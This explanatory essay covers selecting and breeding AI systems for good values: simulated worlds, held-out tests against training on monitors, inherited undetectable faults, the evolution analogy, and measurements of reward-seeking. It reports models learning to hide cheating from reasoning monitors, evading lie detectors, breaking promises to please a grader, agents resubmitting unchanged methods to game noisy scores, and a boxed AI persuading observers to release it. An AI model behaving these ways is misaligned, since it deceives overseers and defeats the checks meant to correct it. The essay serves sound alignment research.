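Developers who write an AI by hand can try to write its values too, but those who evolve one can only choose the starting systems, the algorithm and the conditions. Chalmers finds this particularly worrying, because systems that have evolved by reproducing as much as possible are not especially likely to defer to another species. He still thinks that developers could have some control over the systems' values. Selective breeding gives developers more control than natural selection would, because they can make deference a condition of reproducing, but this works only as far as they can recognise deference.

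Early choices matter because an AI's values may shape those of the systems it builds. In Chalmers's example, people who value scientific progress create an AI that values it too, and that AI naturally creates successors that share this value. Later systems could inherit a mistake in the first system's values in the same way.

Despite his worries, Chalmers had favoured evolution as a route to very advanced AI. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, he called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", thought brain emulation couldn't be extended far enough, and thought simulated evolution was the most likely to work. People would create and monitor the virtual worlds in which it took place. He thought this was also the safest route, provided that the inhabitants never found out about the world outside.

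In his 2010 paper, he is less confident that a simulated world can be sealed off. Such a world is useful only if people can observe it, so some information has to come out. If its inhabitants can communicate with the observers, a very intelligent inhabitant might work out enough human psychology to persuade the observers to release it.

### Bostrom's two objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers evolutionary selection as one of several ways to give an AI its values. He thinks it is one of the less promising ones, although evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once.

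A powerful evolutionary search for AI systems with good character may find a design that meets the formal criterion but not the intention behind it. Suppose the criterion for honesty is that graders find no false statements in a candidate's answers. A candidate can meet it by telling the truth, by making only claims that the graders can't check, or by saying almost nothing. A criterion that captured everything the designers wanted would remove this risk, but anyone who could write one would already have solved the problem that evolution was meant to solve. The search also has to run candidates to score them, including the ones that fail, and a sufficiently capable candidate could do harm while running.

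Bostrom's other objection is moral. If the candidates resemble humans or animals closely enough to suffer, the search will create many suffering minds and discard most of them. A search that tried a thousand candidates in each of a thousand generations would run a million minds to obtain a few good ones. Bostrom calls wrongs done to minds inside a computer "mind crime", and notes that an ethics review board would not approve natural evolution as an experiment.

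The moral objection depends on what the candidates are, and it doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve's matrix programs. A search for good character, however, needs candidates that can deal with others, form plans and face temptation, and these are more likely to be minds that matter morally. A breeder couldn't check whether they can suffer, because there is no agreed test for suffering in AI systems.

### Cannell's simulated worlds

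Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) sets out a plan to select altruistic AI inside closed simulations, which he calls simboxes. Each agent has an architecture, a design for a mind that includes how it learns and what motivates it. The designers place agents of each architecture in a simulated society, where the agents grow up, learn from one another and compete to survive. The designers then keep the architectures whose agents turn out both intelligent and kind.

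Cannell expects every capable agent to start out somewhat selfish, because it needs some drive to learn before it understands anyone else. He thinks this drive would be for empowerment, roughly the ability to influence one's own future. As an agent comes to understand others, its design should gradually replace this drive with concern for their values or their empowerment. An agent that becomes altruistic may therefore have been selfish early in its development, and a breeder who culled on an early score would discard good designs. Cannell wants judges to evaluate the agents many times as they develop.

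Panels of human judges watch from outside. World designers steer an agent into situations where its choice greatly affects others, and the judges score what it does and can inspect its thoughts. The agents don't receive the verdicts, so they can't learn to please the judges. In the most advanced worlds, one agent eventually gains enormous magical powers and must choose whether to give up its life to resurrect and empower everyone else or rule forever at their expense. The designers could also copy the other agents out of several finished worlds and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

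This depends on the agents not knowing that they are being tested, since an agent that knew would have a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell therefore wants low-tech worlds whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Magic would replace technology so that the designers could still see how inventive the inhabitants are. He considers religion a bigger problem than escape. Agents who expect a god to judge them after death also believe that they are being tested, and human societies have repeatedly developed this belief. The designers would have to create worlds without this belief, or with gods who judge people by rules unrelated to altruism.

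Cannell argues that the extra cost could be low. Developers already do many exploratory training runs, and these could take place inside simulations, with one additional run outside for the finished system. The simplest simbox could be a text game run by a language model.

The plan is most open to doubt at the final run, because the designers select an architecture for how its agents turn out in a village with magic and then train it again on human knowledge, which might produce different agents. Cannell hopes that tests in worlds of increasing complexity would show how altruism changes as agents become more capable. Existing language models would make poor subjects for such tests because they have learned from internet text that includes plenty of discussion of simulations and AI testing.

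Cannell partly answers Bostrom's moral objection by suggesting that designers could archive every agent of moral worth instead of discarding it, and revive it later. Storing an agent costs far less than running it. He estimates that a mind as efficient as a human brain would eventually use about 10 watts, or roughly $10 of electricity a year, so running 100 billion of them would cost about $1 trillion a year. Archiving would not prevent suffering during the test, however, and Cannell's worlds are deliberately harsh. He suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible, but for now he gives more weight to the danger of losing control to selfish AI.

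### Choosing among training runs

A laboratory can select for character without building a simulated world. It trains several models, gives each a held-out test (one not used in training), and keeps those that pass. Suppose it trains 1,000 models, half of them bad, and the test rejects 90 percent of the bad models and 10 percent of the good ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
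| Rejected | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Passed | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Of the 500 models that pass, 50 are bad, which is 10 percent. The test has reduced the share of bad models from a half to a tenth, and the laboratory didn't need to know what made them bad. The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

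Here the first ratio on the right is 0.9/0.1, so passing multiplies the odds that a model is good by nine. The protection this gives depends on the starting odds. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott (2025) uses the same test but assumes that only 10 percent of models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended. A model that passes then has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If only 1 percent are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance is about 2 percent.

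The calculation assumes that a laboratory accepts any model above a pass mark. Taking only the top scorer can be worse. If the 50 bad models that pass have all learned to give perfect answers, while the 450 good ones each make one or two mistakes, the top scorer is certain to be bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, analyse a similar choice among a single model's answers. In their analysis, the result depends on whether misaligned answers become more or less common as the score rises.

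### Selecting with a test and training against it

A laboratory could also use the test during training, by penalising the model whenever it fails. MacDermott argues that this is much worse than keeping the test for the end. In his example, every misaligned model that fails has a near neighbour, with almost the same weights, that is just as misaligned but passes. Gradient descent would probably move the model to that neighbour. Nearly every model would then pass, but still only 10 percent would be aligned. Discarding failures and starting again doesn't push any model towards a neighbour that passes.

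MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and finds someone who speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so whoever comes along looks up the translation.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on the test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent but makes the test useless, because every model now passes. The laboratory then has a 60 percent chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50 percent from selection. This could happen if training corrects a model early, before its values have settled and before it is capable enough to fake the answers.

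*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets out a condition for when training against a test is worth the risk. It divides models into aligned ones, misaligned ones that the test can detect, and misaligned ones that it can't. Let $R$ be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned to undetectable models. If training removes all the detectable ones, undetectable models become no more likely than before only when

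$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(\text{detectable})}{P(\text{aligned})}.$$

If 50 percent of models are aligned, 45 percent are detectably misaligned and 5 percent are undetectably misaligned, $R$ must be at least 1.9, so training has to nearly double the ratio of aligned to undetectably misaligned models. Discarding the models that fail the test leaves that ratio unchanged. Even if the test never rejects a good model, the undetectable share rises from 5 to about 9 percent because the detectable models are gone. The laboratory has far fewer bad models overall, but it can't detect any of those that remain.

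Experiments have had mixed results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview, describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without revealing it. In another, the research organisation FAR trained models using a lie detector's verdicts. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, the models could learn to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. When it caught more than about 80 percent, or when training kept the models close to their honest originals, they lied less than 25 percent of the time. A good enough detector can therefore be useful in training, but the laboratory then needs a different detector to check the result.

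Keeping a test separate from training is difficult. The experiments in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* show that training against one measure can weaken another that was not used in training. Laboratories also make the mistake of putting training pressure on behaviour they meant to hold out, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this can happen in many ways.

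### Failed runs and unknown catch rates

Selection also costs money. In MacDermott's example only 18 percent of models pass, so a laboratory would need between five and six runs on average to get one that passes. If each run cost $10 billion, a hypothetical figure from the reply to MacDermott, a model with an even chance of being aligned would cost about $56 billion.

The reply also questions whether the runs are independent, since the same people usually design all of them and change only a few details. Suppose a laboratory's method is equally likely to produce only good models or only bad ones, and the laboratory uses the test in the table. If the first model passes, the chance that it is good is 90 percent. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is good is only 50 percent, because a wrong rejection followed by a correct pass (0.1 × 0.9) is as likely as a correct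 rejection followed by a wrong pass (0.9 × 0.1). After two failures and a pass, it is 10 percent. A laboratory that keeps trying until a model passes, and ignores the earlier failures, will badly overestimate how safe that model is.

Nobody knows the catch rate of a real test as exactly as these examples assume. *Calibrating alignment evals* suggests measuring it by deliberately training faults into models and counting how many of those models the test catches. Suppose 97 percent of models pass a test that never rejects a good one. If the test catches 60 percent of bad models, then 5 in every 100 models were bad and 2 of those passed. If it catches 99 percent, about 3 were bad and almost none passed.

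*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and identified all five correctly. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't show how often the method would catch models that do hide it.

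### When the survivors become parents

If one round of testing cuts the share of bad models from 50 to 10 percent, further rounds would remove the rest if the test's mistakes were pure luck. Each bad model would then have a fresh 90 percent chance of being caught in every generation, and the second round would bring the share down to 1.2 percent.

A bad model often passes a test because of a trait its descendants can inherit. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes. The model generally behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. It would pass a test with no questions about the sea every time, and so would any copies that kept the same fault.

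The table follows the 1,000 models from the earlier example. The survivors of each generation become the parents of the next, and the laboratory repeats the same test, which rejects 10 percent of good models by chance each time. In the last column, 10 percent of the good models' offspring also turn bad in each new generation, and 10 percent of these bad offspring have a fault that the test can't detect.

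| Round | Bad share if the test's mistakes are luck | Bad share if undetectable faults are inherited | The same, with new faults arising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 13% | 20% |

When undetectable faults are inherited, only the first round lowers the share of bad models. After that, the only detectable bad models are newly arisen ones, and the test keeps rejecting some good models, so the bad share slowly rises. Real cases will lie between the columns, because some faults show up only some of the time. A second test that missed different faults would help far more than repeating the first. If its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would reduce the bad share from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

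Descent through outputs, where a new model learns from an older one, has the same weakness. *Offensive Subliminal Learning* proposes choosing well-behaved teacher models and letting their character pass to students this way, but concedes that this moves the problem to choosing the teacher. Screening what the student learns from may not help much either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students wrote their own answers and learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on them. Before training, an AI judge removed the 15 to 20 percent of answers that looked misaligned or incoherent. After training, the students gave misaligned answers 34 to 40 percent of the time, within one percentage point of students trained without the screening.

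### Breeding the training method

A laboratory can also select the method that produces good models and start each training run from the same original weights. A hidden fault in one trained model then disappears when the laboratory deletes that model, but a fault in the method can still spread.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of Claude agents to look for training methods that would correct faults in a small open model. Each team worked on one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents proposed methods, saw how they scored on three to five tests, and could extend one another's code. Chen and colleagues used a held-out test to choose among the leading methods, then examined the winner with an automated audit that they had not used in any selection.

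The winning methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. These figures are somewhat too high, since each is the best of many noisy results. But the top method also beat the original model on the held-out test for all ten faults, and the audit found improvement in almost every case. The variety of tests mattered, because selecting on a single test didn't produce improvements that generalised.

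The agents sometimes exploited the noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One lucky resubmission ranked among the top three methods for its fault, but none of the winning methods came from cheating.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues rejected any set that made the model better at recognising tests, which addresses the problem that Cannell's sealed worlds were meant to avoid. But this experiment used the audit to score the sets, so the audit was no longer an independent check.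 They also didn't test whether the improvements in any of their models would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

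## Evolution, animal breeding and gradient descent compared

Chalmers, Shulman and Bostrom looked to human evolution for evidence that people can build intelligent machines. Other writers see it as a warning, because natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced minds that want other things. If training works the same way, a laboratory could select for honesty and get a system that answers honestly in tests for reasons other than valuing honesty.

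### The argument from human evolution

The argument concerns inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, whether through its own offspring or by helping relatives who carry the same genes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection kept traits only according to how much they raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced humans, who want other things, and who pursue them even when this does nothing for their fitness.
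3. Training likewise keeps whatever improves a system's measured results, and nobody writes the system's goals in directly.
4. So a trained AI may want something other than what its developers trained it for.

The usual examples for the second premise are sweeteners and contraception. Ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit, got more energy from it and left more children. Their descendants still like sweetness, but they sweeten their coffee with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. People also enjoy sex while using contraception to avoid having children.

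Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument its technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a training process a "base optimizer". If it produces a system that itself searches for plans that score well by some objective, they call that system a "mesa-optimizer". In their example, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. Training selects systems only by their results, so a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective survives as long as that objective leads to the right behaviour in the training environment. They call the problem of matching the system's objective to the training objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to choose a training objective that captures what the developers want, and it has no counterpart in evolution because nobody wanted anything from evolution.

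Machine learning has simpler cases of the same kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two programs that did well in training. One was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead. The other was meant to diagnose pneumonia and learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

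Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute brought the argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that what an AI ends up wanting will be linked to what it was trained for in complicated ways that engineers will find hard to predict, just as nobody watching early humans would have predicted that they would invent sucralose. This is one step in the book's argument that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, a thesis that *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full.

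One example is enough to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a mind that wants it. Showing that a mismatch is likely, or would be a disaster, takes much more. Most of the objections are about whether training is similar enough to evolution to support these stronger claims.

### Learning rules and what a brain learns

Natural selection changes genes, which don't contain anyone's knowledge or opinions. Genes build a brain with certain learning rules and built-in rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain, and the brain then learns for decades. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that this makes evolution a bad guide to AI, because developers directly adjust a network's weights, which hold what it has learned. To copy evolution, they would have to give a network a set of learning rules, let it take billions of learning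 steps, delete it, and then adjust the rules slightly for the next one.

Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Human abilities seem to have jumped in this way, but Pope's explanation for that jump wouldn't apply to AI. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In most animals, all this learning is lost at death. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. AI developers have no comparable body of wasted learning that they could suddenly start to use. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but this would be a different process, and people can study it in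 current systems.

Pope also rejects the contraception example as a case of training a system in one environment and then using it in another, because modern humans never lived in the ancestral environment. They grow up with supermarkets and contraceptives, and their brains learn from those surroundings throughout life. He describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same system on different data.

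Pope oversimplifies some of the biology, since young songbirds and whales learn from their elders, so some of what animals learn outlives them. More importantly, alignment depends on how a system behaves in situations its training didn't cover, and a difference in how systems learn doesn't remove that problem. The program that ran past its coin learned the wrong goal without genes or a second level of learning. Pope argues persuasively that we can't use evolution to predict how often trained systems will end up with the wrong goals, but we no longer need evolution to show that they can, because it has happened in AI.

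### Whether selection was ever for fitness

A different objection is that the first premise misdescribes natural selection. Suppose a breeder wants pale moths. In the breeder's population, 60 percent of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version and 40 percent are the dark one. The breeder lets the paler-looking moths mate, and these happen to carry 90 percent of the pale copies and 65 percent of the dark ones. The pale version's share among the parents is then

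$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.65} = 0.675.$$

When a breeder selects for pale wings, the pale-winged version becomes fitter, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Fitness measures how strongly the breeder selected for pale wings, and any other trait someone selected for would also have high fitness.

On this view, natural selection also favours particular traits, though these change with the climate, the predators and the food supply. Human ancestors who wanted sex, wanted children and looked after them left more descendants, and people today still have these traits. Limiting family size is also older than contraception. People sometimes did it by infanticide or neglect, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have had smaller families than farmers. If humans have largely kept their selected traits even though selection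 favoured a shifting mixture, an AI that developers trained steadily for one trait might keep it even more reliably.

A defender of the warning can accept all of this biology. Selection favoured wants that led to reproduction in the conditions of the time but lead to it less reliably now. Similarly, an AI's training favours particular behaviours in particular tests, while its developers hope for something broader. Developers also use more than one criterion. A language model may learn first to predict text, then to please human raters, then to pass coding tests. The objection does improve the prediction, because it suggests that an AI will tend to want the things that training actually rewarded. This is reassuring only if training rewarded what the developers intended.

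### What developers can do that evolution could not

Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill accepted that evolution illustrates why training doesn't automatically produce what one trained for, but thought it a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would maximise their fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers do try to produce AI that behaves well in unfamiliar situations. Developers can watch a system in many environments, including some designed to bring out its worst behaviour. They can shape it in fine detail and, to a limited extent, examine what happens inside it. They can also train it not to want power or copies of itself, desires that natural selection strongly favoured. MacAskill still takes the danger seriously and has put the risk of AI takeover between 1 and 10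 percent.

Defenders of the book reply that the analogy was only meant to apply to a single training run, where it shows that the route from training to preferences is complicated, and that the book's pessimism rests on further premises. Some complications might appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, corrected its own reasoning or built other AIs, or when it has far more options than it had in any test. Testing how an AI would act with those options is difficult because it may not believe they are real, just as a person wouldn't believe an offer to become emperor of the galaxy.

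This reply saves the argument by making it depend less on evolution. If the analogy covers only one uninterrupted training run, it doesn't apply to a laboratory that examines intermediate results and changes its methods. Evolution included no search for misaligned humans, so its record provides no evidence of how often such a search would fail. That evidence has to come from experience with AI, such as the audits and held-out tests that laboratories already use.

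### Breeding as the closer analogy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that AI training resembles animal breeding more than natural selection, and that the breeding analogy supports a much more tentative conclusion. He thought people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both qualities across the range of behaviour seen in humans today. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully, he thought it might keep working at levels of ability well beyond those of humans.

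A breeder picks the trait, controls the animals' living conditions, and can change course when a litter turns out badly. Developers likewise choose the training text, the tasks and the rewards. Dogs are an encouraging case, since most breeds seldom attack people unprompted. Dogs don't maximise their genetic fitness, but this isn't a failure of breeding, because breeders never cared about it. Similarly, an AI should be judged by whether it behaves as its developers hoped, not by whether it maximises its reward in every imaginable situation.

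But a breeder controls only the traits that somebody notices. Although a tiger's bright orange coat is conspicuous to people, the deer it hunts can't tell orange from green, so the colour never put tigers at a disadvantage in hunting. A test for good behaviour may likewise miss undesirable traits in an AI system. Dog breeders also began with a social mammal whose basic nature was already settled, while a neural network could develop in far more ways. And dogs don't have the power to rearrange the world. A superintelligence with a dog's affections might use that power to replace its owners with people who took it for more walks.

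Networks tend to learn fairly simple functions, so their untested behaviour is less random than the tiger example can suggest. Countless functions fit any set of training examples, and many of them behave wildly everywhere else. If networks didn't favour the simpler ones, they would fail on every new example. Untested behaviour therefore depends largely on which simple rule a network learns from the training examples, and this may not be the rule the developers meant. For example, a network may learn "run to the right" instead of "find the coin" because the first rule is simpler.

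### The three processes side by side

| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The breeder | The developer, often through a dataset or an automatic grader |
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The same | The weights, which hold what the network has learned |
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and recombination | The same, with chosen mates | A calculated change to every weight |
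| Information in each step | Little without sex, much more with it | The same, with harsher culling | A great deal from text, very little from pass-or-fail rewards |
| Can the selected system understand the process? | Humans can, since the nineteenth century | No | Increasingly, yes |

The contrast between random and calculated changes matters less than it seems to for the direction in which a population moves. Mutations are random, but selection among them isn't. When traits follow a bell curve and selection is weak, the Price equation leads to a simple rule for how the average traits of a population change, shown here next to the rule for gradient descent:

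$$\Delta \bar z = C\,\nabla \ln \bar w \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\nabla L$$

On the left, $\bar z$ is the list of average traits, $\nabla \ln \bar w$ is the direction in which average fitness rises fastest, and $C$ describes how much heritable variation the population has and how its traits vary together. On the right, $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the error and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Both rules follow a slope, but a population can move only in directions in which it has heritable variation, so a breeder could not produce a six-legged horse by selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends this comparison by writing natural selection, gradient descent and several other learning methods as versions of a single formula.

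Selection and gradient descent both favor whatever raises the score, so gradient descent's greater precision does not protect against a flawed score like the one in the puzzle test.

### How much information a generation carries

In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay worked out how fast selection can put information into a genome. In his model, a genome is a string of $G$ bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

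Without sex, all new variation comes from mutation. Once a genome is clearly better than random, most mutations make it worse, so a line can't afford many of them at a time. Good mutations that arise in different lines can't combine either. Fitness then rises by only about one bit per generation. With sex, the children of two good parents are on average as good as their parents but differ a lot from one another, which gives selection much more to work with. If $f$ is the fraction of bits that are good, fitness in a large enough population rises each generation by about

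$$\Delta F \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi+2}}\,\sqrt{G f(1-f)}.$$

For a genome of 100 million bits, half of them good, this comes to about 3,100 bits per generation. Going from half good to entirely good would take about 25,000 generations, compared with roughly 50 million at one bit per generation. So in this model, the claim that evolution learns one bit per generation holds only for creatures that reproduce asexually.

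A breeder can cull more harshly than MacKay's model does. But keeping one candidate in a thousand still gives the population only $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, of information, even if testing the candidates took months.

Training on text supplies far more information than breeding does. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, that word supplies 2 bits. A million such words supply 2 million bits, and gradient descent can use them to adjust every weight at once. This supports those who say that training can instil far more detailed concepts than breeding, which could not produce a dog that speaks English.

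Reinforcement learning, which works from scores, is closer to breeding in this respect. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however many weights the training program adjusts. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits, even if the attempt ran to thousands of words. Turing's remark about pupils taught only by reward and punishment applies here. Developers use reinforcement learning for much of the training that makes a model pursue goals over many steps, so the breeding analogy fits best at the stage where it matters most. A few bits can still have a large effect, because they mainly select among things the model has already learned to do. But with fewer bits, more goals other than the one the developers intended can fit the verdicts.

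### A system that understands its own selection

For nearly all of human history, nobody could try to maximise genetic fitness because nobody had the concept. Darwin published his theory in 1859, and William Hamilton worked out inclusive fitness only in 1964. A language model, by contrast, learns from human writing what honesty and helpfulness are before its developers begin to reward them, so they can reinforce a concept that is already there. Critics of the evolutionary argument regard this as one of the biggest differences, and they are right that evolution had nothing like it. But a model can learn what people want without adopting it as a goal, and it also learns from the same text how laboratories train and grade models.

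A model that knows this much could aim at the grader's approval directly. Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants to please its grader act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believe:

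1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, so that each copy came to believe its own version.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

They didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested. In one task, the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise at two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

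| Stage of training | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model was honest if it thought honesty would benefit it. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Reading so much about honesty seems to have made the models more honest in general, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

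A second experiment makes it unlikely that later models had merely become more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues used documents to instill beliefs about trivial points of coding style, such as whether the grader likes double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If the models had become more willing to follow any document, the effect should have grown in those cases too.

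They also compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating ones.

These results apply to models without safety training, and the strength of the trend in o3 varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary by type of task, so a model might seek the grader's approval when coding but not in ordinary conversation. Their definition also leaves open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Newer models may be harder to measure. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

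The findings support the warning from human evolution but don't fit its details very well. Humans evolved to want things that once correlated with fitness, and hardly anyone tries to maximise fitness itself. The late o3 model came closer than humans do to pursuing its selection criterion. It had drifted away from what its developers intended and towards what it predicted the grader would reward. Breeders face this danger because their intentions can differ from the criterion they select on, whereas natural selection has no intentions.

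### Why a trait spreads during training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They think debate has relied too much on qualitative arguments, and they introduce a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread or decline. They checked it against several training set-ups and models. *Physics of RL* offers a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

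An invented example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, plus a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The strategy starts with a thousandth of each habit's weight, and each training session multiplies the weight of whatever works in it by 1.01. After 1,000 sessions on one kind of task, the strategy and that task's habit have grown equally, so the strategy still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. If the 1,000 sessions are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit is used in 100 sessions and grows 2.7-fold. The strategy works in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends with nearly eight times the weight of each habit.

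In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning takes over. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A toy model can't show where real training runs lie relative to that line. The rise in grader-following during the o3 run is consistent with the hypothesis, but that run included no comparison of varied and narrow training.

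The hypothesis is a problem for developers because varied training is also the standard way to correct the simpler kind of mistake. A program that has learned to run to the right will stop doing so once it meets enough levels where the coin is on the left. No equivalent task can correct a model that seeks reward. Developers could add tasks in which pleasing the grader conflicts with serving the user, but they would have to reward serving the user, and doing so would then also please the grader. Penalising the model for misjudging what the grader rewards mostly teaches it to predict those rewards more accurately.

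## Traits that arrive along with the selected trait

Reward-seeking can spread during training because it raises the score. A trait can also spread without raising the score if the candidates that score well happen to have it. This happens even when the selector measures the wanted trait perfectly.

Suppose a developer scores four models with a proof checker that makes no mistakes. They prove 9, 8, 5 and 4 theorems, and their answers average 300, 260, 220 and 180 words. The developer keeps the best two and makes two copies of each. Answers in the new generation average 280 words, up from 240, although the checker gave no credit for length.

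The Price equation works for any trait, so it also divides the change in answer length, as it did the rise in puzzle scores, into a selection term and a term for the average change between parent and offspring. The selection term for answer length is +40 words. It depends on whether the wordier models left more descendants, not on why they did. If the developer also fine-tunes the copies, and this happens to shorten their answers by 10 words, the second term is −10 and the total change is +30.

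An unselected trait can change across generations because of which parents the developer keeps, or because children differ from their parents. An AI that designs its own successors, as in Harris's model, could push a trait in the same direction every generation, which would make the second cause matter much more than it usually does in animals.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders want to predict the next generation before it is born, and they use a simpler formula:

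$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population average, and $R$ is how far their offspring's average will be above it. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences that parents reliably pass on. If a flock of chickens averages 2.0 kg, the chosen parents average 2.4 kg and the heritability is 0.5, the offspring will average 2.2 kg. They don't inherit the part of their parents' extra weight that came from eating well or escaping illness. In the Price equation, selection adds 0.4 kg and the second term subtracts 0.2 kg.

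Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the response as a product of three quantities:

$$R = i\,\rho\,\sigma_A$$

The intensity $i$ is the parents' advantage in standard deviations. For a trait that follows a bell curve, keeping the top 20 percent gives an intensity of 1.4. The accuracy $\rho$ is the correlation between what the breeder selects on and what the animals can pass on, and $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of what they can pass on. If the breeder judges each animal by its own performance, the accuracy is $h$, the square root of the heritability, and the formula reduces to the breeder's equation.

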